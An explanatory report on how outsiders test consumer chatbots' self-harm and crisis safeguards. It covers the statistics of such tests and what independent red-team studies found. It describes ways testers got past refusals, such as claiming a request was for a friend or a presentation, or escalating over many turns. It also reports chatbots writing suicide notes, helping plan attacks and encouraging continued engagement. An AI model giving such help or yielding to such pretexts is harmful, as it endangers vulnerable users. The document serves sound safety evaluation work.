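# Independent testing of chatbot safety measures and the disclosure of test results

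## What chatbot safety measures are and who can see them

A consumer chatbot is a conversational AI product that a company offers to the public. Some are general assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Others, such as Character.AI and Replika, are companion apps, which their makers market for social or romantic use. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by the Virginia legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), cites Pew surveys in which about half of American adults and 64% of American teenagers used chatbots. About 14% of adults used them for companionship or emotional support. JCOTS sees little reason to regulate assistants and companion apps differently, because people in distress use both.

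The companies that run these products have added protections for such users. A safety measure is any feature, rule or training step meant to prevent harm to users. A voluntary measure is one that no law required when the company adopted it. The operator is the company that makes the chatbot available, whether or not it built the underlying model. Operators announce their measures in blog posts and help pages, and users can see some of them in use. Evidence of how well they work is harder to find. JCOTS found a "lack of independent, verifiable safety testing" for commercial chatbots.

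### The layers of a chatbot product

Someone typing into ChatGPT or Claude is dealing with several pieces of software, of which the language model is only one. The model is a program that has learned statistical patterns from a huge body of text and uses them to produce a likely reply. The same message can draw different replies on different days, and even the developer cannot know in advance exactly what will come out. Training can make a good reply much more likely but cannot guarantee one, so companies surround the model with other layers:

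- The system prompt is a set of instructions that the model receives before the conversation starts and that the user does not see in the chat window. Anthropic uses Claude's system prompt to give guidance on sensitive conversations, and publishes the text.
- Filters check what goes in and what comes out. Most are classifiers, small AI models that sort text into categories such as "possible self-harm".
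- A router picks which of several models will answer.
- Memory carries information from earlier conversations into new ones.
- Account settings record things like the user's age status and any link to a parent's account.

### One message from a distressed teenager

Suppose a 15-year-old in the United States tells ChatGPT that she wants to hurt herself. (The order of steps here is simplified, and other products arrange them differently.)

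The first protection acts before she types anything. If she gave her real age when she signed up, or if OpenAI's software estimates that she is under 18, she gets a restricted version of ChatGPT, announced in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). The estimate is based on the account's age, the hours when she is active, her usage patterns and the age she stated, according to *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). If the estimate is uncertain, the software applies the teen settings. An adult misclassified as a teenager can correct the error by submitting a selfie to an identity-checking service. A teenager misclassified as an adult has no obvious reason to correct it, and none of the later protections that depend on age will then switch on.

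If the system detects signs of acute distress in a user's message, ChatGPT's router can pass the conversation to a reasoning model, which is slower because it works through the context before answering. OpenAI announced this plan in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), citing its own tests, in which reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently. It later confirmed that it was re-routing sensitive conversations. The switch happens regardless of which model the user picked.

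The chosen model then receives her message together with its instructions, the conversation so far and perhaps something from earlier chats. In May 2026 OpenAI described short safety summaries that carry signs of risk from one conversation to the next. Without such a layer, if a girl mentioned suicide on Monday and opened a new chat on Tuesday, the model would have no sign of the risk. OpenAI reported that the summaries improved safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases by 39% on its then-default model.

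When the model writes its reply, the protection comes from its training. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company has trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions, acknowledge the person's feelings and steer them towards help, which in the United States is the 988 suicide and crisis hotline. A classifier also checks the reply and can block it, with stricter settings for minors.

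Other protections operate outside the chatbot's reply. Anthropic runs a classifier over Claude conversations that can bring up a banner with helplines, and it has added a digital safety plan, a short personal plan for getting through such moments. Claude is for adults only, so the girl should not be using it. In ChatGPT, if her account is linked to a parent's and the system detects possible self-harm, a small team of trained staff reviews the situation. If they see acute distress, they alert the parent by email, text message and phone notification, unless the parent has opted out. In *Introducing parental controls* (2025), OpenAI describes this procedure and concedes that it will sometimes raise false alarms.

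In its August 2025 post, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly name a hotline when a user first mentions suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that its training should have prevented. The company added that its classifiers had missed some content because they rated it as less severe than it was. Users depend more on these classifiers in long conversations, when the model's training can be less reliable.

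### Five common measures

Most of the safety measures that chatbot companies advertise fall into five categories: crisis referrals, break reminders, parental controls, limits on under-18 use and age prediction.

OpenAI introduced break reminders for all ChatGPT users in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). After a long session, a pop-up asks whether this is a good time for a break, and one of its two buttons reads "Keep chatting". Teenagers now get a reminder after 90 minutes of use within three hours, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches 'ChatGPT for Teens' With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026).

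Some companies limit under-18 use more strictly than others. Among products that had been open to teenagers, Character.AI made the strictest change. Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune that the company had announced it would end open-ended chats with its AI characters for under-18s by 25 November 2025. Anthropic bars minors from Claude.ai entirely. Users must affirm that they are 18 or over, a classifier flags anyone who mentions being younger, and the company disables accounts that it confirms belong to minors. OpenAI allows teenagers but gives them a restricted version, which should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.

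The table gives a dated example of each measure. It also compares what a user or parent can observe with what an outsider could learn only from the company's records.

| Measure | Example | What a user or parent can see | What takes company records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break reminder | ChatGPT, 4 August 2025 (OpenAI) | The pop-up | Whether people stop when it appears |
| Crisis referral | ChatGPT, as described on 26 August 2025 (OpenAI) | The hotline in their own chat | How many people in distress never got one |
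| Parental controls | ChatGPT, 29 September 2025 (OpenAI) | The settings, and any alert that arrives | Cases that the software missed or staff set aside |
| Limit on under-18 use | Character.AI, 29 October 2025 (Nolan) | The restriction on a known teen account | How many minors pass as adults |
| Age prediction | ChatGPT, 20 January 2026 (OpenAI) | Whether their own account has teen settings | How often the estimate is wrong, and for whom |

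All five began as voluntary measures, in that the companies did not present them as compliance with any law, but they were not necessarily unprompted. Character.AI restricted teenagers after several lawsuits, and OpenAI consulted the attorneys general of California and Delaware on its parental controls. Later additions are harder to classify because more states now have chatbot laws. JCOTS counted 16 states that had passed them by the end of July 2026, and California enacted three more laws in September. Where a measure is still voluntary, the operator can usually loosen a threshold or drop a feature as freely as it introduced it, and outsiders may have no way to tell.

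Published documents describe chatbot safety measures only in part. *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* (2026), a study in the Balsillie Papers series, compared the websites and technical documents of OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. It found little in the technical documents about how the companies protected individual users, and none of the four websites identified who inside the company was accountable for responsible AI. It found no self-harm policy on xAI's site. Disclosure has improved in places since then. In August 2026 OpenAI began including its own tests against teen-specific standards in its system cards, which report how a model performed before release.

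### The Raine case

Whether such measures work became a public question in August 2025. Adam Raine, who was 16, had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. On 26 August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. Their *Complaint* (2025) makes claims of product liability (for defective design and failure to warn), negligence and wrongful death. It was the first suit of its kind against OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), though Character.AI had faced a similar suit the previous autumn.

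The parents allege that ChatGPT isolated their son from the people close to him and became his "suicide coach", and that OpenAI could have stopped or redirected the conversations. They also allege that the company's own systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content (Arshad, 2025, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*). These allegations are not court findings.

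OpenAI denies liability. In a November 2025 filing, its lawyers argued that the death was "not caused by ChatGPT" (Claims Journal, 2025). They wrote that Adam had told the chatbot his suicidal thoughts began years before he first used it, and that ChatGPT had pointed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing". He objected that OpenAI was blaming Adam for breaking its terms of use by engaging with ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management, 2025).

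The two counts can both be right, because flags come from a classifier and referrals come from the model's replies. A product can generate hundreds of flags and a hundred referrals while the conversation continues. To judge the measure, one would have to read what ChatGPT wrote before and after each referral, but for some months the public could read only excerpts. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI accused the family of quoting the chats selectively. OpenAI submitted the transcripts to the court under seal, and it says the family chose in December to keep only part of them sealed. This partial access required a lawsuit and covers only one user's chats.

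In February 2026, OpenAI reported in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that a court had coordinated a number of mental-health cases over ChatGPT into a single California proceeding. On 14 October, eight state attorneys general announced their own suits, which Bernard and Hendrix describe in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) as coordinated but separately filed.

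### Four terms, applied to the crisis referral

"Testing", "auditing" and "red-teaming" yield different kinds of evidence about a chatbot's safety, though people often use the terms interchangeably. OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT refers people in the United States who express suicidal intent to the 988 crisis line is a convenient example of a safety measure for showing the difference.

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a chatbot fail in order to find its weaknesses. A red-teamer would look for a conversation in which the chatbot never gives the referral, for instance by continuing the chat for hours. One such conversation proves that the failure can happen, but it doesn't show how often ordinary users encounter it, because the tester was trying to cause it.

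In a behaviour test, the tester runs a set of conversations with the chatbot, scores each reply against a standard and reports the failure rate, the share of conversations in which the chatbot broke the standard. Outsiders can do this from ordinary accounts, as Common Sense Media (2026), a children's advocacy group, did with test accounts that represented users aged 13 to 17. Companies also run these tests. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, the model responded appropriately 98.6% of the time to single messages that involved clear risk and 86% of the time in scenarios that unfolded over several messages. The failure rate was 1.4% in one test and 14% in the other, for the same model on the same broad subject, so a percentage means little without a description of the conversations behind it. Anthropic also ran these tests without Claude's system prompt to get a clearer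 view of the model's underlying tendencies, so the results describe the model and not the complete product that people use.

In a controls audit, the auditor checks a company's policies, records and internal procedures against a stated requirement instead of testing the chatbot. Anthropic, for example, has a written protocol on suicidal ideation, which mentions internal procedures for safety concerns that reach the company through user reports or third parties. An auditor could ask to see those procedures, pull a sample of past reports and check whether staff handled them as the protocol prescribes. She might also ask who would notice if a software update stopped the crisis banner from appearing. She could do all of this without sending Claude a message, so a company could pass the audit even if its chatbot gave poor replies.

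The aim of these methods is verification, which means gathering enough evidence for an outsider to accept or reject a specific claim without relying on the company's word. An outsider with black-box access can send messages and read replies but cannot see the model, its instructions or the company's records. She can establish that the referral to 988 appears in her own test conversations. To conclude that it appears for users in general, she would also have to know that her test account got the same model, instructions and filters as theirs, and that her conversations resembled real ones with people in distress.

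## What it takes to verify a safety claim

When a company says that its chatbot has a safety measure, it may be claiming that the measure exists, that it works as described, that it reduces harm, or that the company follows its own procedure for building and checking it. Each claim needs different evidence, some of which is much easier for outsiders to get.

### Four kinds of claim

Outsiders can often check that a measure exists. On 2 September 2025 OpenAI promised parental controls for ChatGPT within a month, and by the end of that month parents could find them in the settings. Re-routing to another model is harder to see. Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, wrote in a post quoted by Willison (2025) that the switch happens message by message and that ChatGPT will name the active model when asked. A user can therefore send a sensitive message and ask which model is active, but the answer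 comes from the product she is trying to check and covers only her own account on that day.

To check that a measure works as described, a tester needs a clear standard for a good reply and a sample of conversations like those users really have. The operator holds the real conversations, though anyone can write test conversations.

A claim that the measure reduces harm is much harder to verify, because a user can read an excellent reply and still not call the hotline. Researchers would have to compare what happened to similar people with and without the measure, perhaps by switching it on for some accounts earlier than for others. Someone would also have to link the operator's records of who had the measure to hospital and coroner records of who came to harm, without exposing the people in them. The study could also take a long time. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation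 and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, note that consequences in mental health unfold over months and years, long after the graders have finished.

Most of the evidence that a company follows its own procedure is inside the company. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI promised to add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to the standard safety tests for future models, and it reported having done so when it released GPT-5.1. The published scores are good evidence that someone ran the tests. An auditor would also want the dated results and the record of who approved the release, to find out whether a bad score could have delayed it.

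### OpenAI's October 2025 figures

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) is a useful case because it contains far more numbers than most companies publish. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) puts that at roughly 1.2 million people. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent.

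The remaining figures concern how ChatGPT replied after an update to its default model, GPT-5. The table lists the ones on suicide and self-harm.

| OpenAI's figure | What it depends on | What an outsider could do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | Private logs and OpenAI's detection methods | Nothing comparable |
| About 65% fewer replies fall short of the standard in real use | Private logs and OpenAI's grading | Nothing comparable |
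| 91% of replies to hard cases met the standard, up from 77% | More than 1,000 private test conversations and automated graders | Write new hard cases and grade the replies |
| 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, an older model | 630 replies and clinicians whom OpenAI recruited | Recruit other clinicians to grade new replies |
| Over 95% reliability in long conversations | A private set of long conversations, selected as likely to fail | Run new long conversations |

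For the last three rows, an outsider could write a test similar to OpenAI's but could not repeat the original. If she wrote her own hard cases and ChatGPT scored 80%, nobody could tell whether OpenAI's 91% was too generous or her cases were harder. Bentley and colleagues avoid this problem by publishing the code and scoring guide for VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk. Another team can therefore run the same test and compare the results.

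The figures from private logs have a different weakness, because very rare conversations are hard to count. If 500 of a million messages (0.05%) show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the detection software catches 90% of those but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the rest, it will flag 450 messages correctly and about 1,000 by mistake. OpenAI acknowledges this trade-off in a footnote and warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve. If the company measured the 65% improvement only on conversations that its software had caught, the figure leaves out those the software missed, where the chatbot may also have overlooked the risk.

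The 65% is also a relative figure, and OpenAI did not publish the rate behind it. A fall from 10% to 3.5% would be a 65% reduction, and so would a fall from 0.1% to 0.035%. The figures measure only ChatGPT's replies, and don't show whether users came to harm after their conversations.

### Hard cases and real conversations

OpenAI picked the test conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies, and it wrote that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". A score of 91% on these hard cases therefore doesn't mean that ChatGPT gives a poor reply to 9% of suicidal users. OpenAI tests on hard cases because, if a model already scores 99.9% on easy ones, the company can't use them to tell whether the next model is better.

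Converting the test score into a real-world failure rate requires knowing how common hard conversations are. Suppose ChatGPT fails in 9% of hard conversations and 0.1% of ordinary ones. If 5% of real conversations are hard, the overall failure rate is about 0.5%. If half are hard, it is about 4.6%. OpenAI could estimate the mix from its logs, but an outsider would have to guess.

In OpenAI's own results, the measured improvement varies with the choice of conversations. In the 91% test, the share of failing replies fell from 23% to 9%, a reduction of about 61%. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports two more self-harm tests, graded by language models, that compare the August and October versions of the same default model. The score rose from 87.4% to 93.3% on conversations about self-harm intent, a reduction in failures of about 47%, and from 80.5% to 89.0% on requests for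 instructions, a reduction of about 44%.

The gap is wider for psychosis and mania. The test score rose from 27% to 92%, an 89% cut in failures, while OpenAI estimated a 65% cut in real use. This may be partly because OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly. A new model that was no better overall, but failed on different cases, would also score higher on such a test. Clinicians also preferred the new model's replies to GPT-4o's, so I would not dismiss the improvement, but the size of the jump is weak evidence of how much users benefited.

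### How many tests are enough

Suppose instead that the test conversations perfectly resemble real ones. A tester runs 300 of them on one version of a chatbot (one exact combination of model, instructions, filters and settings) and sees no failures. What can she conclude?

A tester who sees no failures in 300 conversations can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is no more than about 1%. If the rate were 1%, each conversation would have a 99% chance of going well, and the chance of all 300 going well would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A higher rate would make that result even less likely. Dividing three by the number of tests gives roughly the same limit, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.

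Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who were reporting no serious complications from keyhole surgery. They looked at published series in which no patient had lost a limb or died from a major blood vessel injury. The results were still compatible with a risk of 4 in 1,000 operations in the largest series and 120 in 1,000 in the smallest.

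A tester can use the same reasoning to work out how many conversations she needs to find a rare failure. If a failure occurs once in 1,000 conversations, the chance of missing it in *n* conversations is 0.999ⁿ, which drops below 5% at 2,995 conversations.

| Independent tests | Highest failure rate still plausible if none fail (95% confidence) | Chance of seeing a one-in-1,000 failure at least once |
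|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 3% |
| 300 | About 1% | 26% |
| 1,000 | About 0.3% | 63% |
| 2,995 | About 0.1% | 95% |

If each of the 1.2 million people in OpenAI's estimate had one relevant conversation a week, a failure rate of 0.1% would mean 1,200 failures a week. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) gives the difference in scale between testing and actual use as a reason why tests miss failures that appear later, even when the test questions are realistic.

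The limit is also looser for any smaller group of users. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, describes applying the rule of three to age and gender subgroups. If only 30 of the 300 conversations used teenage accounts, the tester could rule out only failure rates above about 10% for teenagers.

Researchers have found more efficient ways to estimate how often rare failures occur. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered a model's internal activity to make harmful replies more common, then corrected the count for this. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary counting. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) left the model unaltered and used its internal signals to decide which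 partly written replies to continue. A tester with black-box access can use neither method, so she has to run thousands of conversations.

### Repeated prompts and long conversations

The arithmetic above works only if the tests are independent. A tester who sends each of 30 prompts ten times also collects 300 replies, but she learns less than she would from 300 different prompts, because a chatbot that handles a prompt well once will probably do so again.

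The standard correction is to divide the number of replies by the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a paper on testing the cultural values of language models, gives as 1 + ρ(*m* − 1). Here *m* is the number of replies per prompt, and ρ measures how alike those replies are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The result is the number of independent tests the replies count as. With ten replies per prompt and a ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so 300 replies count as about 55 tests and the 1% limit becomes about 5.5%. With a ρ of 1, they count as 30 tests and the limit is about 10%. When no reply has failed, the tester can't estimate ρ from the results and has to assume a value.

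This correction can be large. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that allowing for related questions tripled the margin of error on one popular language model test. The correction also matters when reading outside studies of chatbots. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collected 30,000 replies from 30 prompts and allowed for the repetition in its statistical model, but a careless reader could still mistake 30,000 for the number of situations tested.

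Repeats are useful because a single reply may not reveal a rare failure. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to five small, openly available models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when they took one reply per request, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% when they took 10,000. They also found that innocent rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a tester can infer little about one prompt from even an exact rate for another. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, makes the same distinction between a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions and its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. More repeats give a better estimate of accuracy on the fixed set, but a tester who wants to generalise also needs more prompts.

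Long conversations are harder to test because each reply depends on what came before. A conversation with 100 replies therefore counts as only one independent test of a long conversation, even though the chatbot could fail at any reply. If each reply had a 0.1% chance of failure, independently of the others, about 9.5% of such conversations would contain at least one failure. OpenAI has said that safety training can degrade as a conversation grows, so the real risk may be concentrated near the end.

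OpenAI does not specify in its text whether "over 95% reliability" in long conversations refers to replies or to whole conversations. The distinction matters because if 95% of replies were acceptable and failures were independent, only about 36% of 20-reply conversations would be free of failures.

Long tests are also expensive to run and grade, so researchers tend to cap their length. Bentley and colleagues stopped their simulated conversations at 20 turns or 4,000 words. Language models played the users, and clinicians gave mixed ratings of how realistic these simulated users were. Results from such a test can't be applied to someone who has talked to a chatbot every night for months.

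### When the graders disagree

The arithmetic so far depends on everyone being able to recognise a failure. OpenAI reported that its clinicians agreed with one another 71–77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable, but some agreement happens by chance. Two graders who each approved 80% of replies at random would agree on 68% of them.

Researchers measure agreement between graders with statistics such as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when graders agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), two experts and an automated grader judged 100 counselling dialogues. The automated grader matched the experts' verdicts 78–87% of the time, but kappa was only 0.33–0.39. Researchers usually call values in that range "fair", and OpenAI used the same word for its clinicians' reliability.

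Jafari and colleagues studied why experts disagree by having three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot replies on eight factors after a 90-minute training session. The psychiatrists' reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where anything below 0.40 counts as poor, and replies about suicide and self-harm were among the most divisive. Most of the disagreement came from different standards rather than carelessness. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies a two out of five for clarity about the chatbot's limits, because that psychiatrist wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI. Another thought suggesting professional help was enough and gave the same replies threes, fours and fives. Averaging their ratings produces a score that reflects neither standard, and adding more psychiatrists would not fix that.

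A more detailed scoring guide can help graders agree. In the VERA-MH study, three clinicians from a pool of six rated each of 90 conversations on a 30-item form, with items such as whether the chatbot asked a direct question about suicidal thoughts. Their chance-corrected reliability was 0.77, and an automated grader agreed with their consensus at 0.81. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, so the exercise is worth repeating with others. Cantor and colleagues asked an even narrower question, whether a reply directly answered the prompt, and their automated grader matched human coders on 289 of 300 replies. But a direct answer can be the right one, for example when someone asks for help with suicidal thoughts. Graders agree more readily on narrow questions, but the answers tell us less about safety as a whole.

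Grading errors also distort the measured failure rate. If a chatbot fails in 1% of conversations, and an automated grader catches 90% of the failures but wrongly flags 5% of the good conversations, the measured rate will be about 5.9%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows how to correct for this by having people label a sample of the same kind of replies. In this example, subtracting the 5% false-alarm rate from 5.9% and dividing by 85% (the 90% minus the 5%) gives roughly 1%. Errors that make the measured rate too low are more dangerous. If a grader misses half of all failures, 300 conversations with no flagged failures rule out only a failure rate above about 2%.

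### What a behaviour test can prove

A behaviour test can find a failure, but it cannot prove that a chatbot is safe if "safe" means that it never fails, because no number of clean conversations brings the plausible failure rate down to zero. Few companies claim that their chatbots never fail, though. OpenAI wrote that in rare cases its model "may not behave as intended", so a single terrible transcript, however serious for the person involved, does not contradict the company's claim.

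Once a safety claim includes a number, tests can support or contradict it. Suppose a company claims a failure rate of at most 1%. If the claim is true, 300 independent tests should produce no more than three failures on average. Seven or more would be strong evidence against the claim, since that would happen less than 4% of the time at a rate of 1%. No failures at all would support the claim at 95% confidence. Even if the claim is true, a 1% failure rate may well be unacceptable for a product with 1.2 million users at risk each week.

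The tester must also limit her conclusion to what she tested. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a study that reports no harm from a treatment to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. A chatbot tester should answer the same questions in her report. She might say that she drew 300 scenarios at random from a published collection of 5,000, ran each one once for up to 20 turns on adult accounts in the United States, and had clinicians grade them with a published guide. If ChatGPT gave a crisis referral every time the guide required one, she could say with 95% confidence that the version she tested would fail in no more than about 1% of conversations drawn from that collection, provided that the clinicians did not miss any failures. She would need evidence from OpenAI's logs to extend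 the claim to ChatGPT's actual users.

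## What independent tests of chatbots have found

Academics, journalists and campaign groups have tested most of the large consumer chatbots. Chatbots tend to do well when a user makes a plain statement about suicide or asks once for something obviously dangerous, but worse when the warning signs are indirect or the user keeps trying. Products also differ a great deal. In one 2026 comparison, the same attacks succeeded two-thirds of the time against Gemini's app and one time in 20 against Meta AI's.

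### Single questions about suicide

Ryan McBain of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, led the best-known test of single questions. His team wrote 30 questions about suicide, and 13 psychologists and psychiatrists sorted them into five levels of risk. In October 2024 the researchers sent each question 100 times to each of three models, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They labelled each of the 9,000 replies as direct if it answered the question, or indirect if it refused or only referred the user to a hotline. The journal *Psychiatric Services* published the study on 26 August 2025, the day the Raines sued OpenAI, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered 'High Risk' Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds*.

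The models' replies matched the clinicians' ratings at the extremes of risk. No model directly answered a very-high-risk question, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk ones. Between those extremes, the level of risk made little difference. ChatGPT answered high-risk questions directly 78% of the time and low-risk questions 73%. Claude answered high-risk questions directly 69% of the time and Gemini 20%, according to Live Science's *'Extremely alarming'*.

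ChatGPT also tended to avoid direct answers where they would have been useful, such as when asked where to find help for suicidal thoughts. Gemini's figure was low partly because it generally avoids the subject. One of the researchers said in the Harvard Gazette's *How close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling* (2025) that it refused to answer even low-risk questions. Gemini's 20% also came from a single question, so a different question could have changed it considerably.

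A June 2026 review, *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, reports the same pattern across four studies and calls McBain's the most robust. However, the studies do not all fit that pattern closely. In one of the others, which used cases of military veterans, the chatbots rated the most acute patients as less at risk than clinicians did.

McBain's team reached the models through cloud platforms for software developers, so the test bypassed the routers and account settings of the consumer apps. By the time the study appeared, OpenAI had moved ChatGPT to GPT-5. Live Science therefore tried a few of the riskier questions in the apps themselves. The logged-out version of ChatGPT answered a very-high-risk question after two high-risk ones. It removed the user's question as a possible policy breach but still gave a detailed answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered a very-high-risk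 question with no lead-up and offered no support services. Live Science ran only a handful of queries, and it found that search engines could return similar information.

OpenAI responded by citing its blog post of 26 August, in which it reported that GPT-5 gave fewer poor replies in mental health emergencies than the previous model. Google said that it trains its models to recognise signs of suicide risk, and noted that Gemini had been the least likely to answer in McBain's study. Google did not comment on the reply Live Science had received. Anthropic did not respond.

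### Simulated teenagers

McBain's questions included no information about who was asking. For its 2025 report *Fake Friend*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that campaigns against online hate and disinformation, invented three 13-year-olds: a depressed girl, a girl fixated on losing weight and a boy interested in alcohol and drugs. The researchers opened a free ChatGPT account for each, registered the age as 13, and spent up to two hours working through 20 prepared prompts and improvising follow-ups to the replies.

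ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, gave the depressed girl advice on how to injure herself "safely" within two minutes of sign-up. It wrote her a suicide plan within 65 minutes and suicide notes within 72. When it refused a request, the testers could get an answer by claiming the information was for a friend or a presentation.

The researchers also sent each of the 60 prompts to the model 20 times through its API, the interface that software developers use. They labelled 638 of the 1,200 replies (53%) as harmful, meaning that the answer could lead to injury or unsafe behaviour. API requests don't come from a ChatGPT account with a registered age, so the 53% doesn't measure how often teenagers receive harmful replies or how well protections tied to age work. It also covers only prompts that the CCDH wrote to probe dangerous subjects. The screen recordings are better evidence about minors, because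 OpenAI's system had been told that those users were 13, but three conversations are too few to estimate a rate.

In the transcripts, ChatGPT also frequently offered helpful information, such as a crisis hotline, according to KPUG 1170's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*. OpenAI said in a statement included in FOX 29's *ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to teens in watchdog test, new report finds* that some conversations begin harmlessly and "can shift into more sensitive territory", and that its work was ongoing.

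The CCDH later compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. Quinn's *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* reports that the CCDH sent each model 120 prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse. GPT-5 gave 63 harmful replies (53%) and GPT-4o gave 52 (43%), according to Futurism. Imran Ahmed, the CCDH's chief executive, accused OpenAI of delivering an "upgrade" that generates even more potential harm. The results are weak evidence for his claim, because a gap of 11 or more would occur about one time in six if the two models were equally safe and the replies were independent.

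GPT-5 made follow-up suggestions that encouraged the user to continue in 99% of cases and GPT-4o in 9%, according to CCDH slides on the website of Better Internet for Kids (2026), a European Union initiative. That difference is too large to be due to chance. OpenAI seems to have since dealt with part of the problem for teenagers. When Common Sense Media tested the teen version of ChatGPT in 2026, the follow-up questions had largely gone, but the chatbot still used other language that invited users to stay, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026).

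### Teenagers who seem to be planning violence

In 2026 the CCDH and CNN tested ten chatbots with simulated users who appeared to be planning school shootings, bombings or assassinations. The CCDH published the results as *Killer Apps*. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the prompts included clues to the user's motive, such as racist remarks or the vocabulary of incel forums.

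Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their tests, for instance with maps of schools or advice on choosing a weapon. Perplexity helped in 100% of its replies and Meta AI in 97%. Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time, and Claude also discouraged the user in 76% of its replies. Character.AI actively encouraged violence seven times, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Meta told CNN it had taken steps to fix the problem. Google and OpenAI said they had introduced new models since the tests.

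Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* calls the findings eyebrow-raising but limited in scope and statistical rigour. The responses are also harder to score than those in a test of suicide questions. A campus map is harmless in nearly every conversation, so whether a chatbot should have withheld one depends on how clearly the earlier messages pointed to an attack. The encouragement from Character.AI can be scored without judging how clear those messages were.

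### The same attacks on four products

*Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) came closer to comparing companies under equal conditions. The three McGill University researchers tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI in May and June 2026. They wrote ten forbidden requests covering six categories of harm from a Canadian online safety bill, including child self-harm, cyberbullying and terrorism.

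An openly available language model played the user. It opened with a harmless topic, such as coping with school pressure, and worked towards the forbidden request over up to 20 messages. A second model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how convincing and specific it was, with 0 for any refusal. An attack succeeded if a reply reached 0.75, which the researchers treat as full compliance. They aimed to run every request three times in English and three times in French, both through the API and in the consumer app. Each figure in the table is the share of 60 attacks that succeeded.

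| Product | API | Consumer app |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 62% | 67% |
| ChatGPT | 62% | 38% |
| Claude | 2% | 7% |
| Meta AI | No public API | 5% |

Each figure comes from 60 attacks, so the gap between Gemini and Claude is far too wide to be due to chance, but the gap between Claude's two figures (one success and four) could easily be. The simulated user was determined and knew how to get round a refusal, so these are not failure rates for ordinary users. The successful attacks also varied in seriousness. All four successes against Claude's app involved help with faking intimate images, which in this test meant little more than pointing to tools. Gemini's app completed a case file on a fictional 14-year-old's overdose, including the amount taken, in two of six attempts.

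ChatGPT's app looks safer than its API, but the two ran different models. The app mostly used the smaller GPT-5.3-mini and sometimes the more capable GPT-5.5, while the API tests used GPT-5.3-chat. The researchers couldn't tell whether the app seemed safer because of its extra protections or because of the different models. Tests run only through the API, like those by McBain's team, may therefore understate or overstate the safety of the app that people use.

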